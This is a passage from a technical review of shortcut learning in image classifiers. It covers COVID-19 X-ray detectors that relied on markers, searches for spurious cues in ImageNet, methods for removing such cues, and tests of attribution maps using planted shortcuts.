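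Any edit to an X-ray might change a network's output, so for each of these three results the researchers also made 1,000 edits with random patches of the same size. None of the random swaps lowered the output for the positive X-ray as much as swapping the marker did. For the negative X-ray, the reported p-value of 0.005 implies that four of the 1,000 random swaps had a larger effect than the marker, and the figure for the shoulders is the same. This control makes it unlikely that a visible seam explains the results. But the tests were on individual X-rays, so we cannot infer from them the share of patients for whom a marker would decide the diagnosis.

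The three methods did not examine every cue equally well:

| Cue | Attribution maps | Converted X-rays | Edits of that cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laterality markers | Often highlighted | Often added or removed | Large effect |
| Arrows and notes | Highlighted in GitHub images | Often added or removed | None reported |
| Shoulder position | Highlighted in positive images | Border brightness changed, perhaps for this reason | Moderate effect |
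| Diaphragm and heart outline | Highlighted | No change reported | None reported |
| Lungs | Sometimes highlighted | Opacity changed | None reported |

The evidence that the diaphragm and heart outline were shortcuts comes from attribution maps and the researchers' knowledge of radiology. The evidence for the markers is much stronger. There, the map helped identify what to edit, whereas the lower score on external data had shown only that something was wrong.

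### Why similar sources did not help

The researchers had expected Dataset II to contain fewer shortcuts, but it did not. Maguolo and Nanni had suggested looking for negative images that resembled those in the COVID-19 repository, and the Spanish collections in Dataset II were more alike. But every image in BIMCV-COVID-19+ was positive and every image in PadChest was negative, so an image's source still revealed its diagnosis. PadChest came from a single hospital and an earlier period, so its images could have differed enough for a network to distinguish the two collections.

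Training a network to ignore the source of an X-ray does not solve the problem when source and diagnosis always coincide, because a network that discards all information about the source also discards the diagnosis. In Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study supply both COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that external tests can miss a shortcut that works at the new hospital too, as the chest tube might in pneumothorax cases. They trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray, which had AUCs of about 0.95 or higher even on the other dataset. A COVID-19 detector could therefore pick up either cue in new hospitals. From this and the drop in AUC, they concluded that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from signs of the disease.

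The data tables in their preprint allow a rough check of that argument. In Dataset II, AP views made up 58.1% of the positive source and 4.7% of the negative source. Ranking by view alone would give an AUC of 0.5 + (0.581 − 0.047)/2, or about 0.77. In Dataset I, however, AP views were less common in the mostly positive source (26%) than in the negative one (40%), so the same ranking would give 0.43. A detector that learned this cue from Dataset II would be misled by it on Dataset I. Men were more common in the positive source of both datasets, but ranking by sex gives an AUC of only about 0.54. Neither cue can explain much of the external scores of 0.76 and 0.70. Patient position may explain more, because the researchers found that it differed in the same way in both datasets, but they did not measure how much.

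### Small samples of maps and use in hospitals

In a news post by the University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School, where the audit took place, Janizek warns that a detector may appear to behave well if one looks at only a few X-rays. Some of the audit's maps did highlight the lungs. If a detector visibly relies on a marker in 20% of images, the chance that five randomly chosen maps all miss it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With 50 maps, it is about 0.001%. Three or four example maps in a paper are therefore weak evidence of how a detector behaves, even if its authors did not choose the most flattering ones.

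According to the post, DeGrave knew of evidence that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, but not whether they used it for patients or only for research. Complete records do not exist, and he considered it safe to assume that such detectors were rarely or never used clinically, because doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests and hospitals feared liability. The post calls COVID-Net one of the faulty models, but the audit supports this only indirectly, because it examined similarly built networks.

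### The review of 2,212 papers

The audit looked closely at one type of detector. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, surveyed the whole field. They searched for papers from January to early October 2020 that used machine learning on chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. In their preprint, the numbers shrink at each step:

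| Step | Papers |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 2,212 |
| Relevant by title or abstract | 415 |
| Kept after reading the full text | 319 |
| Documented well enough for detailed review | 61 |
| Of potential clinical use | 0 |

Roberts and colleagues judged that none of the 61 models had good enough evidence to be trusted. They did not test the models, so this does not mean that all 61 used shortcuts. Only 22 of the 61 papers were about diagnosing COVID-19 from X-rays. The 258 papers they dropped for poor documentation may include some good detectors.

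Still, the conditions for a shortcut were common in the reviewed papers. In 45 of the 61, the choice of patients carried a high risk of bias. Sixteen used the children's X-rays as a comparison group, often without mentioning that the patients were aged one to five. And 47 tested their model only on images from the same source as the training data, where a model that relied on a source shortcut would still score well.

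Of the 13 papers with an external test, 12 used images separate from their training data. In the other, the team tested on what Roberts and colleagues call a "Frankenstein dataset", a collection assembled from other collections and released under a new name. The team didn't realise that it contained both of the collections they had trained on.

Roberts and colleagues recommend showing which regions of an image influenced a decision, for example with saliency maps, and call such evidence necessary for adoption in clinics. Many developers already offered these maps.

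### Heatmaps as reassurance

*An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* describes a detector with an AUC of 0.925 on held-out images and 0.839 and 0.798 on two external sets. The paper presents Grad-CAM maps as an illustration that the network recognised lung lesions. Of 38 X-rays of infected patients that the original radiology reports had described as normal, the detector labelled 17 as COVID-19, while none of the seven radiologists in the study got more than two right.

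The detector may have used signs of disease too faint for people to see, or it may have used a shortcut. A heatmap over the lungs cannot show which, particularly in images where radiologists see no lesion to compare it with. The modest drop in performance on external images is better evidence than the heatmaps that the detector used signs of disease.

An attribution map that highlights the lungs does not establish that the detector recognises the disease. The lungs fill much of a chest X-ray, and Grad-CAM maps are coarse, so some overlap is likely whatever the network uses. A shortcut can also lie within the lungs. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its settings, can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 datasets. Since both affect the whole image, a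 map centred on the lungs does not rule them out.

In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux studied a detector that worked on lungs another network had first segmented from the X-ray. Their LRP maps highlighted areas that radiologists also consider potentially important for COVID-19, but their experiments still pointed to a bias in the dataset.

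Showing the network only the lungs makes the attribution map even less informative, because all the relevance must then fall within them. The effect on accuracy can be more useful. In *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images for the automatic detection*, Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez (2020) trained a network on more than 79,500 X-rays prepared in three ways. Its accuracy was lowest, at 91.5%, when it received only the lungs, though the researchers consider this version the most explainable. The lower accuracy may mean that the other versions used cues outside the lungs, but errors in isolating the lungs could also have removed signs of disease.

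### Work since the pandemic

Later studies have mostly confirmed the problem and refined the tests for it. *Mask of Truth* (2025) masked different parts of medical images and measured how well networks still classified them. The results for chest X-rays gave strong evidence of shortcuts. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the AUCs showed no such evidence, and the attribution maps could not show whether the networks used shortcuts, because a network may use the wrong feature within the correct region.

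Newer network designs do not seem to solve the problem. Janizek told Physics World that the design had little effect in the audit, while better data made a sizable difference. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a similar finding from a comparison across four large chest X-ray collections. No design was consistently robust when the source of the images changed, and the datasets were the main reason for failures.

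Some developers now check the images before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcuts such as patient positioning and text as a major reason COVID-19 research produced so few clinically viable models. Its free software gives developers an overview of a large collection and suggests which X-rays to inspect by hand.

Some detector papers omit the tests that the audit used. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026) describes a network that separates COVID-19 from viral pneumonia and was tested on an independent set of images from one hospital. Its authors acknowledge that they did not mask the markers, the borders or the area outside the lungs, and made no attribution maps. They therefore cannot rule out that the network relies on a shortcut, even though it passed an external test.

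## Searches of large datasets and attempts to remove the shortcuts found

Studies of a single class or disease found the copyright tag, the surgical ink and the X-ray markers, so these examples don't show how common such shortcuts are. Three teams have searched for shortcuts across ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training photographs each. They identified candidates in many classes, though the number depends heavily on what each team counts as a shortcut.

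Researchers have also tried to make classifiers stop using the cues. The results are a test of the attribution maps too, because if a map shows the true cause of an error, removing the model's reliance on that cause should make the error less common.

### How the searches chose what to show people

Nobody can inspect 1.3 million attribution maps, so each team had a program pick out a few examples per class for people to judge.

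Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, used SpRAy, which groups the attribution maps of a class by where the relevance lies. PASCAL VOC has only 20 classes, so a person could compare the eigengaps by eye. For ImageNet, the researchers computed a separability score for each class, which divides the scatter between clusters of maps by the scatter within them. For example, if one cluster has maps at 0 and 1 on some axis and another has maps at 9 and 10, the scatter of the two centres around their mean is 40.5 and the scatter within the clusters is 1, a ratio of 40.5. If the first cluster has maps at 0 and 4 and the second at 6 and 10, the ratio is 18/16, or about 1.1. A person then inspected the clusters in high-scoring classes to decide whether any involved a shortcut.

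Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, started from neurons instead. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, because the neurons in such a network respond to features that people can recognise more easily. For each class, they took the five neurons in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class score on average. For each neuron, workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps for those images, and versions altered to activate it even more.

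The altered images helped where a heatmap was ambiguous. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the neuron responded to the wires. Five workers judged whether each neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background, giving 5,800 judgements for 232 classes with five neurons each.

A network with 2,048 neurons in that layer and 1,000 classes has to reuse neurons, so a single neuron may respond to unrelated things in different classes. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, therefore looked for combinations of neurons. They multiplied each neuron's activation by its weight for class $k$ and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training images of the class differ most. The class score then splits into one contribution per direction plus a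 constant:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + c_k$$

A bird feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird photographs, and one of the components responded to feeders. To see what a component represents, the researchers started with a plain grey image and changed it to increase $\alpha_l$. For this component, the resulting image showed a feeder and no hummingbird.

A researcher then judged ten components per class, marking a component only if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images that most strongly activated the component all contained that thing, and the Grad-CAM maps lay mostly off the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A second person checked the 337 marked components and kept 322.

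### How many cues they found

| Search | Classes judged by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anders and colleagues | 103 of 1,000 | Watermarks, borders, mannequin heads and other cues |
| Singla and Feizi | 232 | 160 cues in 93 classes |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | 1,000 | 322 cues in 233 classes |

The shares of affected classes, 40% for Singla and Feizi and 23% for Neuhaus and colleagues, measure different things. Singla and Feizi counted anything that often appears with an object but is not part of it. They also chose their 232 classes from those that several models recognised best and worst, so the classes are not a random sample. Neuhaus and colleagues looked only for *harmful* cues, which can trigger the class when the object is absent. They credit the neuron method with 630 cues in 357 classes, which must include classes beyond the original 232, and attribute much of the difference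 to their own stricter criteria.

Both searches probably missed some cues. Singla and Feizi found more cues among a class's fourth and fifth neurons than among its first three, which suggests that neurons further down the list would have yielded more. Neuhaus and colleagues report that the neuron method missed the bird feeder because the top neurons for hummingbirds all responded to similar images.

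The SpRAy search found examples more like the copyright tag. Many photographs of cartons had a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle, and some photographs of garbage trucks had a watermark in the bottom left corner. Photographs of stoles often showed them on mannequins, and the maps highlighted the mannequins' heads. For swimming trunks, one cluster consisted of bare male torsos. It was the third most distinct of 32 clusters, and the first two contained ordinary swimming trunks, so automatically picking the most distinct cluster would have missed the shortcut.

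To check the separability score, Anders and colleagues examined the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. The score predicted well which of the highest-scoring classes contained a suspicious cue, but it was nearly useless for the other classes, and some of the lowest-scoring ones contained cues too. Because the researchers judged the photographs by eye, the check measures how well the score finds suspicious images but doesn't measure how often the network relied on the cues in them.

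### How much the cues affect predictions

Singla and Feizi measured a network's reliance on a cue by adding random noise to part of an image. They avoided black patches because a network may fail on them simply because it has never seen one. For each cue, they used the 65 training images that most activated the corresponding neuron, and they used heatmaps to control where the noise went.

On these images, a standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the drakes (male ducks). Noise on cues such as the water lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. The drake is an extreme example, but in 34 of the 93 classes with a cue, noise on some cue lowered accuracy at least 20% more than noise on some part of the object. This comparison can overstate the networks' reliance on cues, because it can set the most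 important cue against the least important part. Adding noise to all the cues in an image lowered accuracy about as much as adding noise to all the object parts in each of the four standard networks tested.

Tests with noise can only show that a network uses the water when a duck is also present. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore collected real photographs that contain a cue but not the object. They searched the 9 million pictures in OpenImages for strong activations of a component, and two people confirmed that the object was absent. Their test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. Classifiers mistook feeders for hummingbirds, graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas. Some labelled a photograph of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

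The score for a cue is an AUC, which for the feeder is the chance that a photograph of a hummingbird gets a higher hummingbird probability than a photograph of a feeder with no hummingbird. The robust network used in the search averaged 0.630 over the 100 cues. Standard networks trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet did better. ConvNeXt-L, for example, averaged 0.803, and ViT-B averaged 0.850.

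These figures do not measure how often the cues cause errors in everyday use, because a photograph entered the set only if at least two of four classifiers had already assigned it to the wrong class. The set is best used to compare classifiers on known cues. It also confirms that the components correspond to real errors, which a heatmap highlighting a feeder cannot do when the picture also contains a hummingbird.

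### Models pretrained on larger collections

More training data should help if it shows the cue without the object. The 21,000-class version of ImageNet has classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it can learn to label a feeder as a feeder rather than as a bird. Neuhaus and colleagues found that pretraining on this version raised the average AUC of ConvNeXt-L from 0.803 to 0.910 and that of ViT-B from 0.850 to 0.917. The networks still often confused flags with flagpoles and shopfronts with bookshops. Two models pretrained on LAION-2B, a much larger collection of web images, scored no better, at 0.879 and 0.912.

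Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues reported in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025) that models that learn from images without labels also have shortcuts. An experiment by Bender, Delzer and colleagues in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) suggests how much pretraining helps when the cue is very strong. The task was to detect cancer in microscope images of tissue, and the researchers chose 1,000 training images for which the hospital an image came from almost always indicated the diagnosis.

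The researchers measured *average group accuracy*, which gives equal weight to the four combinations of diagnosis and hospital. A classifier that relied only on the hospital would score about 50%. A network trained from scratch scored 55.3%. UNI, a large pretrained pathology model, scored 67.9% when they adjusted the whole model and 70.6% when they trained only a final layer. So UNI depended less on the hospital, but still relied on it heavily.

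### What removing a cue can show

If an attribution map correctly suggests that a horse classifier relies on copyright tags, removing that reliance should stop the classifier from labelling tagged cars as horses. But its accuracy on the held-out test set may fall. In the invented example, model B would go from recognizing 80% of the horses to about 75%. Recognizing more of the untagged horses would require further training on what horses look like.

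An attempt to remove a shortcut can fail even when the attribution map was right, because the method may not have removed the cue. Any improvement may also have another cause, such as the extra training. A convincing experiment therefore needs test images in which the cue is missing or misleading, and a comparison model that received the same extra training without the correction.

### Penalising relevance on the cue

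The most direct use of an attribution map is to make it part of the training. The developer marks a region $M$ that should not matter, such as a coloured plaster beside a mole, and adds the relevance in that region to the training error. One simple version is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{d \in M} R_d^2$$

where $R_d$ is the relevance of pixel $d$ and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Rieger and colleagues applied a penalty of this general kind to skin images with coloured patches in 2020. Their method computes relevance by contextual decomposition, which separates the contribution of a chosen part of the input from the rest.

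Anders and colleagues object that such training may correct the map without correcting the classifier. They point to work showing that a network can be changed to produce almost any map while its predictions stay the same. A low penalty therefore does not guarantee that the network has stopped using the plaster. A later method, *Right Reason ClArC* (class artifact compensation), penalises sensitivity to a direction inside the network that represents the cue, instead of relevance on marked pixels. It did well in the comparison by Bender and colleagues, described below.

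### Adding the cue to every class

In *augmentative ClArC*, Anders and colleagues add a cue, such as a watermark that appears only on cartons, to images of all classes and continue the training. Once the watermark appears equally often on everything else, it no longer helps to identify a carton.

They first tried it on handwritten digits, with 20% of the images of one digit in a distinctive colour. When they coloured all the test images, the accuracy of some networks fell to about 10%, which means those networks assigned nearly every digit to the class that had been coloured in training. After further training with coloured images of every digit, all the networks classified coloured digits almost as accurately as ordinary ones, at about 99%.

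The results on ImageNet varied more. The researchers continued training a VGG-16 network on 100 classes, with the cue added to some of the images, and trained a comparison network the same way without the cue. They then pasted the cue onto every test image.

| Cue | Effect of the added training, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Pattern of puzzle pieces (jigsaw puzzle) | Large gain, to about 50% accuracy, where the comparison network collapsed |
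| Chinese characters (carton) | Clear gain |
| Mannequin head (stole) | Slight gain |
| Watermark (garbage truck) | Slight gain at best |
| Small Alibaba watermark (carton) | No visible gain |
| Rounded image corners (stole) | Little effect |

The LRP maps clearly highlighted the watermark in the garbage truck class, and the added training reduced its relevance. Yet pasting the watermark onto every test image hardly affected either network, perhaps because it raised the "garbage truck" score without making it the highest. A map can therefore correctly identify evidence that a network uses and still make the harm look greater than it is.

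### Suppressing an internal direction

Some cues are hard to paste onto an image. A torso has no fixed shape or position, for example. A developer can instead look for the cue in a network's internal activations. Anders and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the cue from those of images without it. The direction $v$ that best separates them, scaled to length 1, is a *concept activation vector*. *Projective ClArC* then sets every image's activations $a$ to the same value along that direction:

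$$a' = (I - vv^T)\,a + vv^T z$$

Here $z$ is the average activation of images without the cue. If $v$ is (1, 0), $z$ is (0.2, 4) and an image has activations (3, 5), the result is (0.2, 5). The first number no longer depends on the cue, and the second is unchanged. The method needs no retraining, but this also means the network cannot learn anything better. Anders and colleagues say it will not improve generalisation, and recommend it for estimating more fairly how well a network does without the cue.

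The researchers tried the method on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin images in which coloured plasters appear only beside ordinary moles. A network that treats a plaster as a sign of a harmless mole could miss a cancer. When the researchers added the plaster direction to the activations in a deep layer, the average probability the network assigned to the correct diagnosis fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and the average probability it assigned to an ordinary mole rose from 0.51 to 0.94. Projection brought both almost back to their original values.

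This recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because the projection removes anything along the direction the researchers had just added. They acknowledge this and also examined attribution maps of unaltered images, where relevance moved from the plasters to the moles, but all of these images showed ordinary moles. A better test would use photographs of melanomas with plasters beside them, which the collection does not contain.

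Problems arise when the direction captures more than the cue. If $v$ in the example were (0.8, 0.6), projection would change the second number too. Something similar seems to have happened with a network trained to distinguish men from women in Adience, a collection of face photographs. The network used shirt collars as a sign of a man. Anders and colleagues derived the collar direction from photographs of men with and without collars, and it also seems to have captured uncovered ears. In photographs of women wearing collars, where a correction matters most, the collar's relevance did not fall reliably and sometimes rose. The network's overall accuracy also fell.

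Neuhaus and colleagues developed a related method, *SpuFix*, which works on the class score. For each component in the set $S_k$ of harmful cues, it removes any positive contribution:

$$f_k^{\text{fix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\big(\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\big)$$

Suppose a photograph of bees on a feeder has a bee score of 5 and a hummingbird score of 9, with 6 of the 9 coming from the feeder component. The correction lowers the hummingbird score to 3, so the network labels the photograph "bee". To use SpuFix on another network, the researchers look for the direction in that network whose values rise and fall with those of the original component across the training images of the class, which requires no new labels.

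| Network | Average AUC before | Average AUC after | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| EVA-G | 0.919 | 0.925 | 89.8% | 89.8% |

These results come from real photographs of the cue without the object, so they test the diagnosis better than hand-altered activations do. SpuFix closed about 36% of the gap to a perfect AUC in the robust network, where the researchers had found the components, and between 7% and 21% in the other three networks. The gains confirm that the components contributed to the errors. Most of the errors remained, perhaps because the matching directions were imprecise or because the networks also recognised the cues in other ways.

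The robust network lost 0.6 points of accuracy on ordinary test images, and Neuhaus and colleagues argue that this is partly a good sign. Cropping often cuts the object out of test photographs labelled "puck" or "balance beam", so only a network that guesses from the surroundings classifies them correctly.

### Retraining on generated counterexamples

In *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), Bender and colleagues use the same generated images to find a shortcut and to train the network not to rely on it. Suppose a network has learned to associate smiling with a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. An image generator makes small changes to a photograph of a serious person until the network classifies it as "smiling". If the generator has only made the tag more visible, a teacher, who can be a person or another program, rejects the change. The altered photograph then goes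 into the training set with the label "serious", and the network trains again. The process repeats with new images, and the generator should gradually shift from changing the tag to changing the mouth.

The method does not require anyone to name the tag in advance, and it does not use attribution maps. It can also deal with cues that a map would not reveal. One of the datasets has 1,507 images of rat ovaries, and the task is to tell young egg follicles from growing ones. Biologists distinguish them by the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, and size alone gives the right answer 82% of the time. A map would highlight the follicle whether the network used its size or its cells.

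Bender and colleagues compared CFKD with other methods on five datasets:

- Squares: the brightness of a square, with the brightness of the background as the cue
- Smiling: faces with a planted copyright tag
- Blond: hair colour, with gender as the cue
- Tissue: cancer, with the hospital as the cue
- Follicles: growth stage, with size as the cue

For all but the follicles, they used 1,000 images and a very strong link between label and cue. Two of the rival methods do not use explanations. *Group DRO* trains the network to reduce its error on the group where it performs worst, and *deep feature reweighting* retrains only the last layer on a balanced set of images. The table gives average group accuracy in per cent.

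| Method | Squares | Smiling | Blond | Tissue | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Generated variations without a teacher | 54.9 | 63.1 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Group DRO | 61.3 | 56.3 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 79.2 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| Projective ClArC | 78.6 | 65.9 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| Right Reason ClArC | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
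| CFKD | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

The two ClArC methods act on a direction that represents the suspected cue, and both raised accuracy on every dataset. Since the score gives equal weight to images in which the cue is misleading, this is good evidence that the cues had caused many of the errors. The higher accuracy also qualifies the claim that projection cannot improve generalisation, because projection can prevent errors on images with a misleading cue even though it teaches the network nothing new.

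CFKD ranked first on four of the five datasets, but its teacher had a large advantage. In most of the experiments, the teacher was another network trained on additional data from which the researchers had removed the misleading link. A developer with such data could use that network instead. Bender and colleagues point out that the rival methods also had help, because they were given perfect labels for the cue. They tested human teachers only on the squares, with a weaker link. The human teachers also improved the network, but less than the trained teacher did. With a teacher that answered at random, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so the improvement depended on the teacher's answers and not just on the extra images.

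The choice of image generator also mattered. With three other generators, accuracy on the tissue images was 55.3%, 50.8% and 48.4%, no better than the original network's 55.3%.

### The 2026 comparison

Delzer and Bender re-implemented five of these methods in 2026: CFKD, projective ClArC, Right Reason ClArC, Group DRO and deep feature reweighting. They tested them under deliberately hard conditions, with few images and a very strong misleading link that was also present in the validation set. The methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, and CFKD improved generalisation most consistently. Both had helped to develop CFKD, so this is not an independent confirmation of its lead.

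Delzer and Bender's results on labelling are more informative about attribution maps. All the methods except CFKD need labels showing which training images contain the cue. They ran each of these methods once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. The clustering worked poorly when the cue was complex or when very few images broke the link between cue and class, which are the cases where developers most need help. Having few images that broke the link also made it hard to choose settings for the correction methods, because a validation set with only a handful of them gives an unreliable score.

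Earlier benchmarks by other groups were less favourable to correction methods. According to Delzer and Bender, results were often mixed, and in some of these benchmarks ordinary training did as well as the leading methods. But the benchmarks did not include CFKD or Right Reason ClArC.

### When the map improves but the model may not

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2021), Viviano and colleagues tested whether moving a network's relevance from the wrong region to the right one helps it generalise. They trained networks to ignore whatever lay outside regions that experts had marked as relevant. Some of the training methods improved performance on images from a different distribution, but networks whose maps matched the marked regions better did not reliably generalise better. As with chest X-rays, the cause of poor generalisation may be a cue that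 has no particular location or lies within the right region.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, asked whether better-placed maps are more faithful. They trained a network to recognise three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. The training included a term that rewards consistent Grad-CAM maps. If the image is flipped, for example, the map should flip with it. They used the tumour outlines only to check the maps, not for training.

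| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistency term |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Maps with their strongest point inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of relevance inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

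The scores in the last three rows measure faithfulness by changing the image. The insertion score tracks the predicted probability while a program adds the original pixels to a blank image, starting with those the map ranks highest. The deletion score tracks it while the program removes pixels in the same order, and the region removal score does something similar with whole patches. After the new training, the maps agreed better with the tumours, but one faithfulness score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

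The experiment used only one dataset, one network design, one kind of map and one random seed. The differences in the faithfulness scores are about as large as the variation between the five test splits, and such scores depend on what replaces the removed pixels. The experiment therefore does not show that the maps became less faithful, but it does show that reporting only their agreement with the tumours would have given too favourable a picture.

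Both networks classified more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, even though fewer than 13% of the maps had their strongest point inside the tumour. As Wallis and Buvat had argued, the choice of slice can predict the tumour type in this dataset. The networks may have used that cue, or Grad-CAM may have misplaced the relevance, and Akter and colleagues do not claim to know which.

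## Experiments with planted shortcuts

A planted shortcut is a cue that experimenters add to training images on purpose, such as a hospital tag pasted onto the X-rays of one class. Because the experimenters know where the cue is and can test whether a model relies on it, they know what a correct attribution map should highlight.

Researchers who plant a shortcut can train some models that rely on it and others that do not, then check the first group's attribution maps for misses and the second group's for false alarms. Shortcuts found in real data do not allow the same check. Editing the horse photographs confirmed that a classifier relied on the copyright tag, but nobody has a complete list of the cues it used, so nobody can count the ones its maps missed. Researchers are probably also less likely to publish a map that revealed no shortcut.

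### Checking that the model relies on the cue

A model may not use a cue that was added to its training images. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) built a dataset and models in which some features mattered more than others by design, and found that certain attribution methods were more likely to give false alarms. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a misleading background and found that the attribution methods they tested could reveal it.

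In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) dispute the standard used in the background test. Their model, trained on the same pictures of dogs and birds, was highly accurate whether it saw only the animals, only the backgrounds or both, so a map that highlighted the dog might have been right.

One way to make a classifier depend on a planted cue is to randomize the labels first. In a two-class set of bird photos, the experimenter keeps each label with probability $r$ and flips it otherwise, then adds a cue, such as a watermark, to every image with one of the new labels. A model that ignores the cue can expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, nothing about a bird predicts its new label, so a model that gets 95% of the test images right must be using the watermark.

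Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, left the labels alone and measured each model's reliance instead. Their *spurious score* is an intervention test. It takes images without the cue that the model does not assign to class $j$, the class that carried the cue in training, and gives the share that switch to $j$ once the cue is added:

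$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x_{\text{cue}}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for image $x$, and $x_{\text{cue}}$ is the same image with the cue added. If a model assigns 160 hand X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag changes 144 of those predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on a cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every cue.

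The experiment therefore compares very heavy reliance with almost none, and many natural shortcuts would fall in between. In the study of surgical ink, the classifier correctly classified 90 of the 107 harmless moles as harmless when they had no ink, but adding ink caused it to flag between 41 and 58 of those 90. The spurious score for these moles would be between 0.46 and 0.64, which is too low to count as reliance in this experiment.

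### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues trained models to sort hand X-rays into five age groups (12,282 training images), knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis (5,778) and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The planted cues were a small tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of the pre-puberty group. The researchers used a small network and a ResNet-50, and trained five models with different random seeds for each condition.

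The experiments tested four attribution methods: gradient maps, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients with a black baseline, and guided backpropagation. Each method was scored by comparing pairs of maps with the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), which measures how alike two pictures look and equals 1 when they are identical.

| Measure | What it compares | A good method scores |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Map from a model that relies on the cue, for an image with the cue, against an ideal map that highlights only the cue | High |
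| False alarm, ideal map | Map from a normal model, for an image with the cue, against the same ideal map | Low |
| False alarm, two models | Maps from both models for an image with the cue | Low |
| Unknown cue | Maps from both models for an image without the cue | Low |

For the tag on hand X-rays, the average scores were as follows:

| Method | Known cue | False alarm, ideal map | False alarm, two models | Unknown cue |
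|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Maps from models that relied on the tag were more similar to the ideal map (0.65 to 0.81) than maps from models that did not (0.46 to 0.61). The gap was only 0.09 for gradient maps and about 0.2 for integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. For gradient maps on the dog photographs, the order was reversed, with 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that did not. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps can highlight a visible cue but also tend to highlight it when the model ignores it.

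### Why the scores are not error rates

A false-alarm score of 0.56 is the maps' average similarity to the ideal map, not the share of maps that were false alarms. Every map might have resembled the ideal map moderately, or half might have resembled it closely and the rest hardly at all. To get an error rate, the researchers would have had to decide how much attribution on the tag counts as an alarm and count the maps that exceeded that amount.

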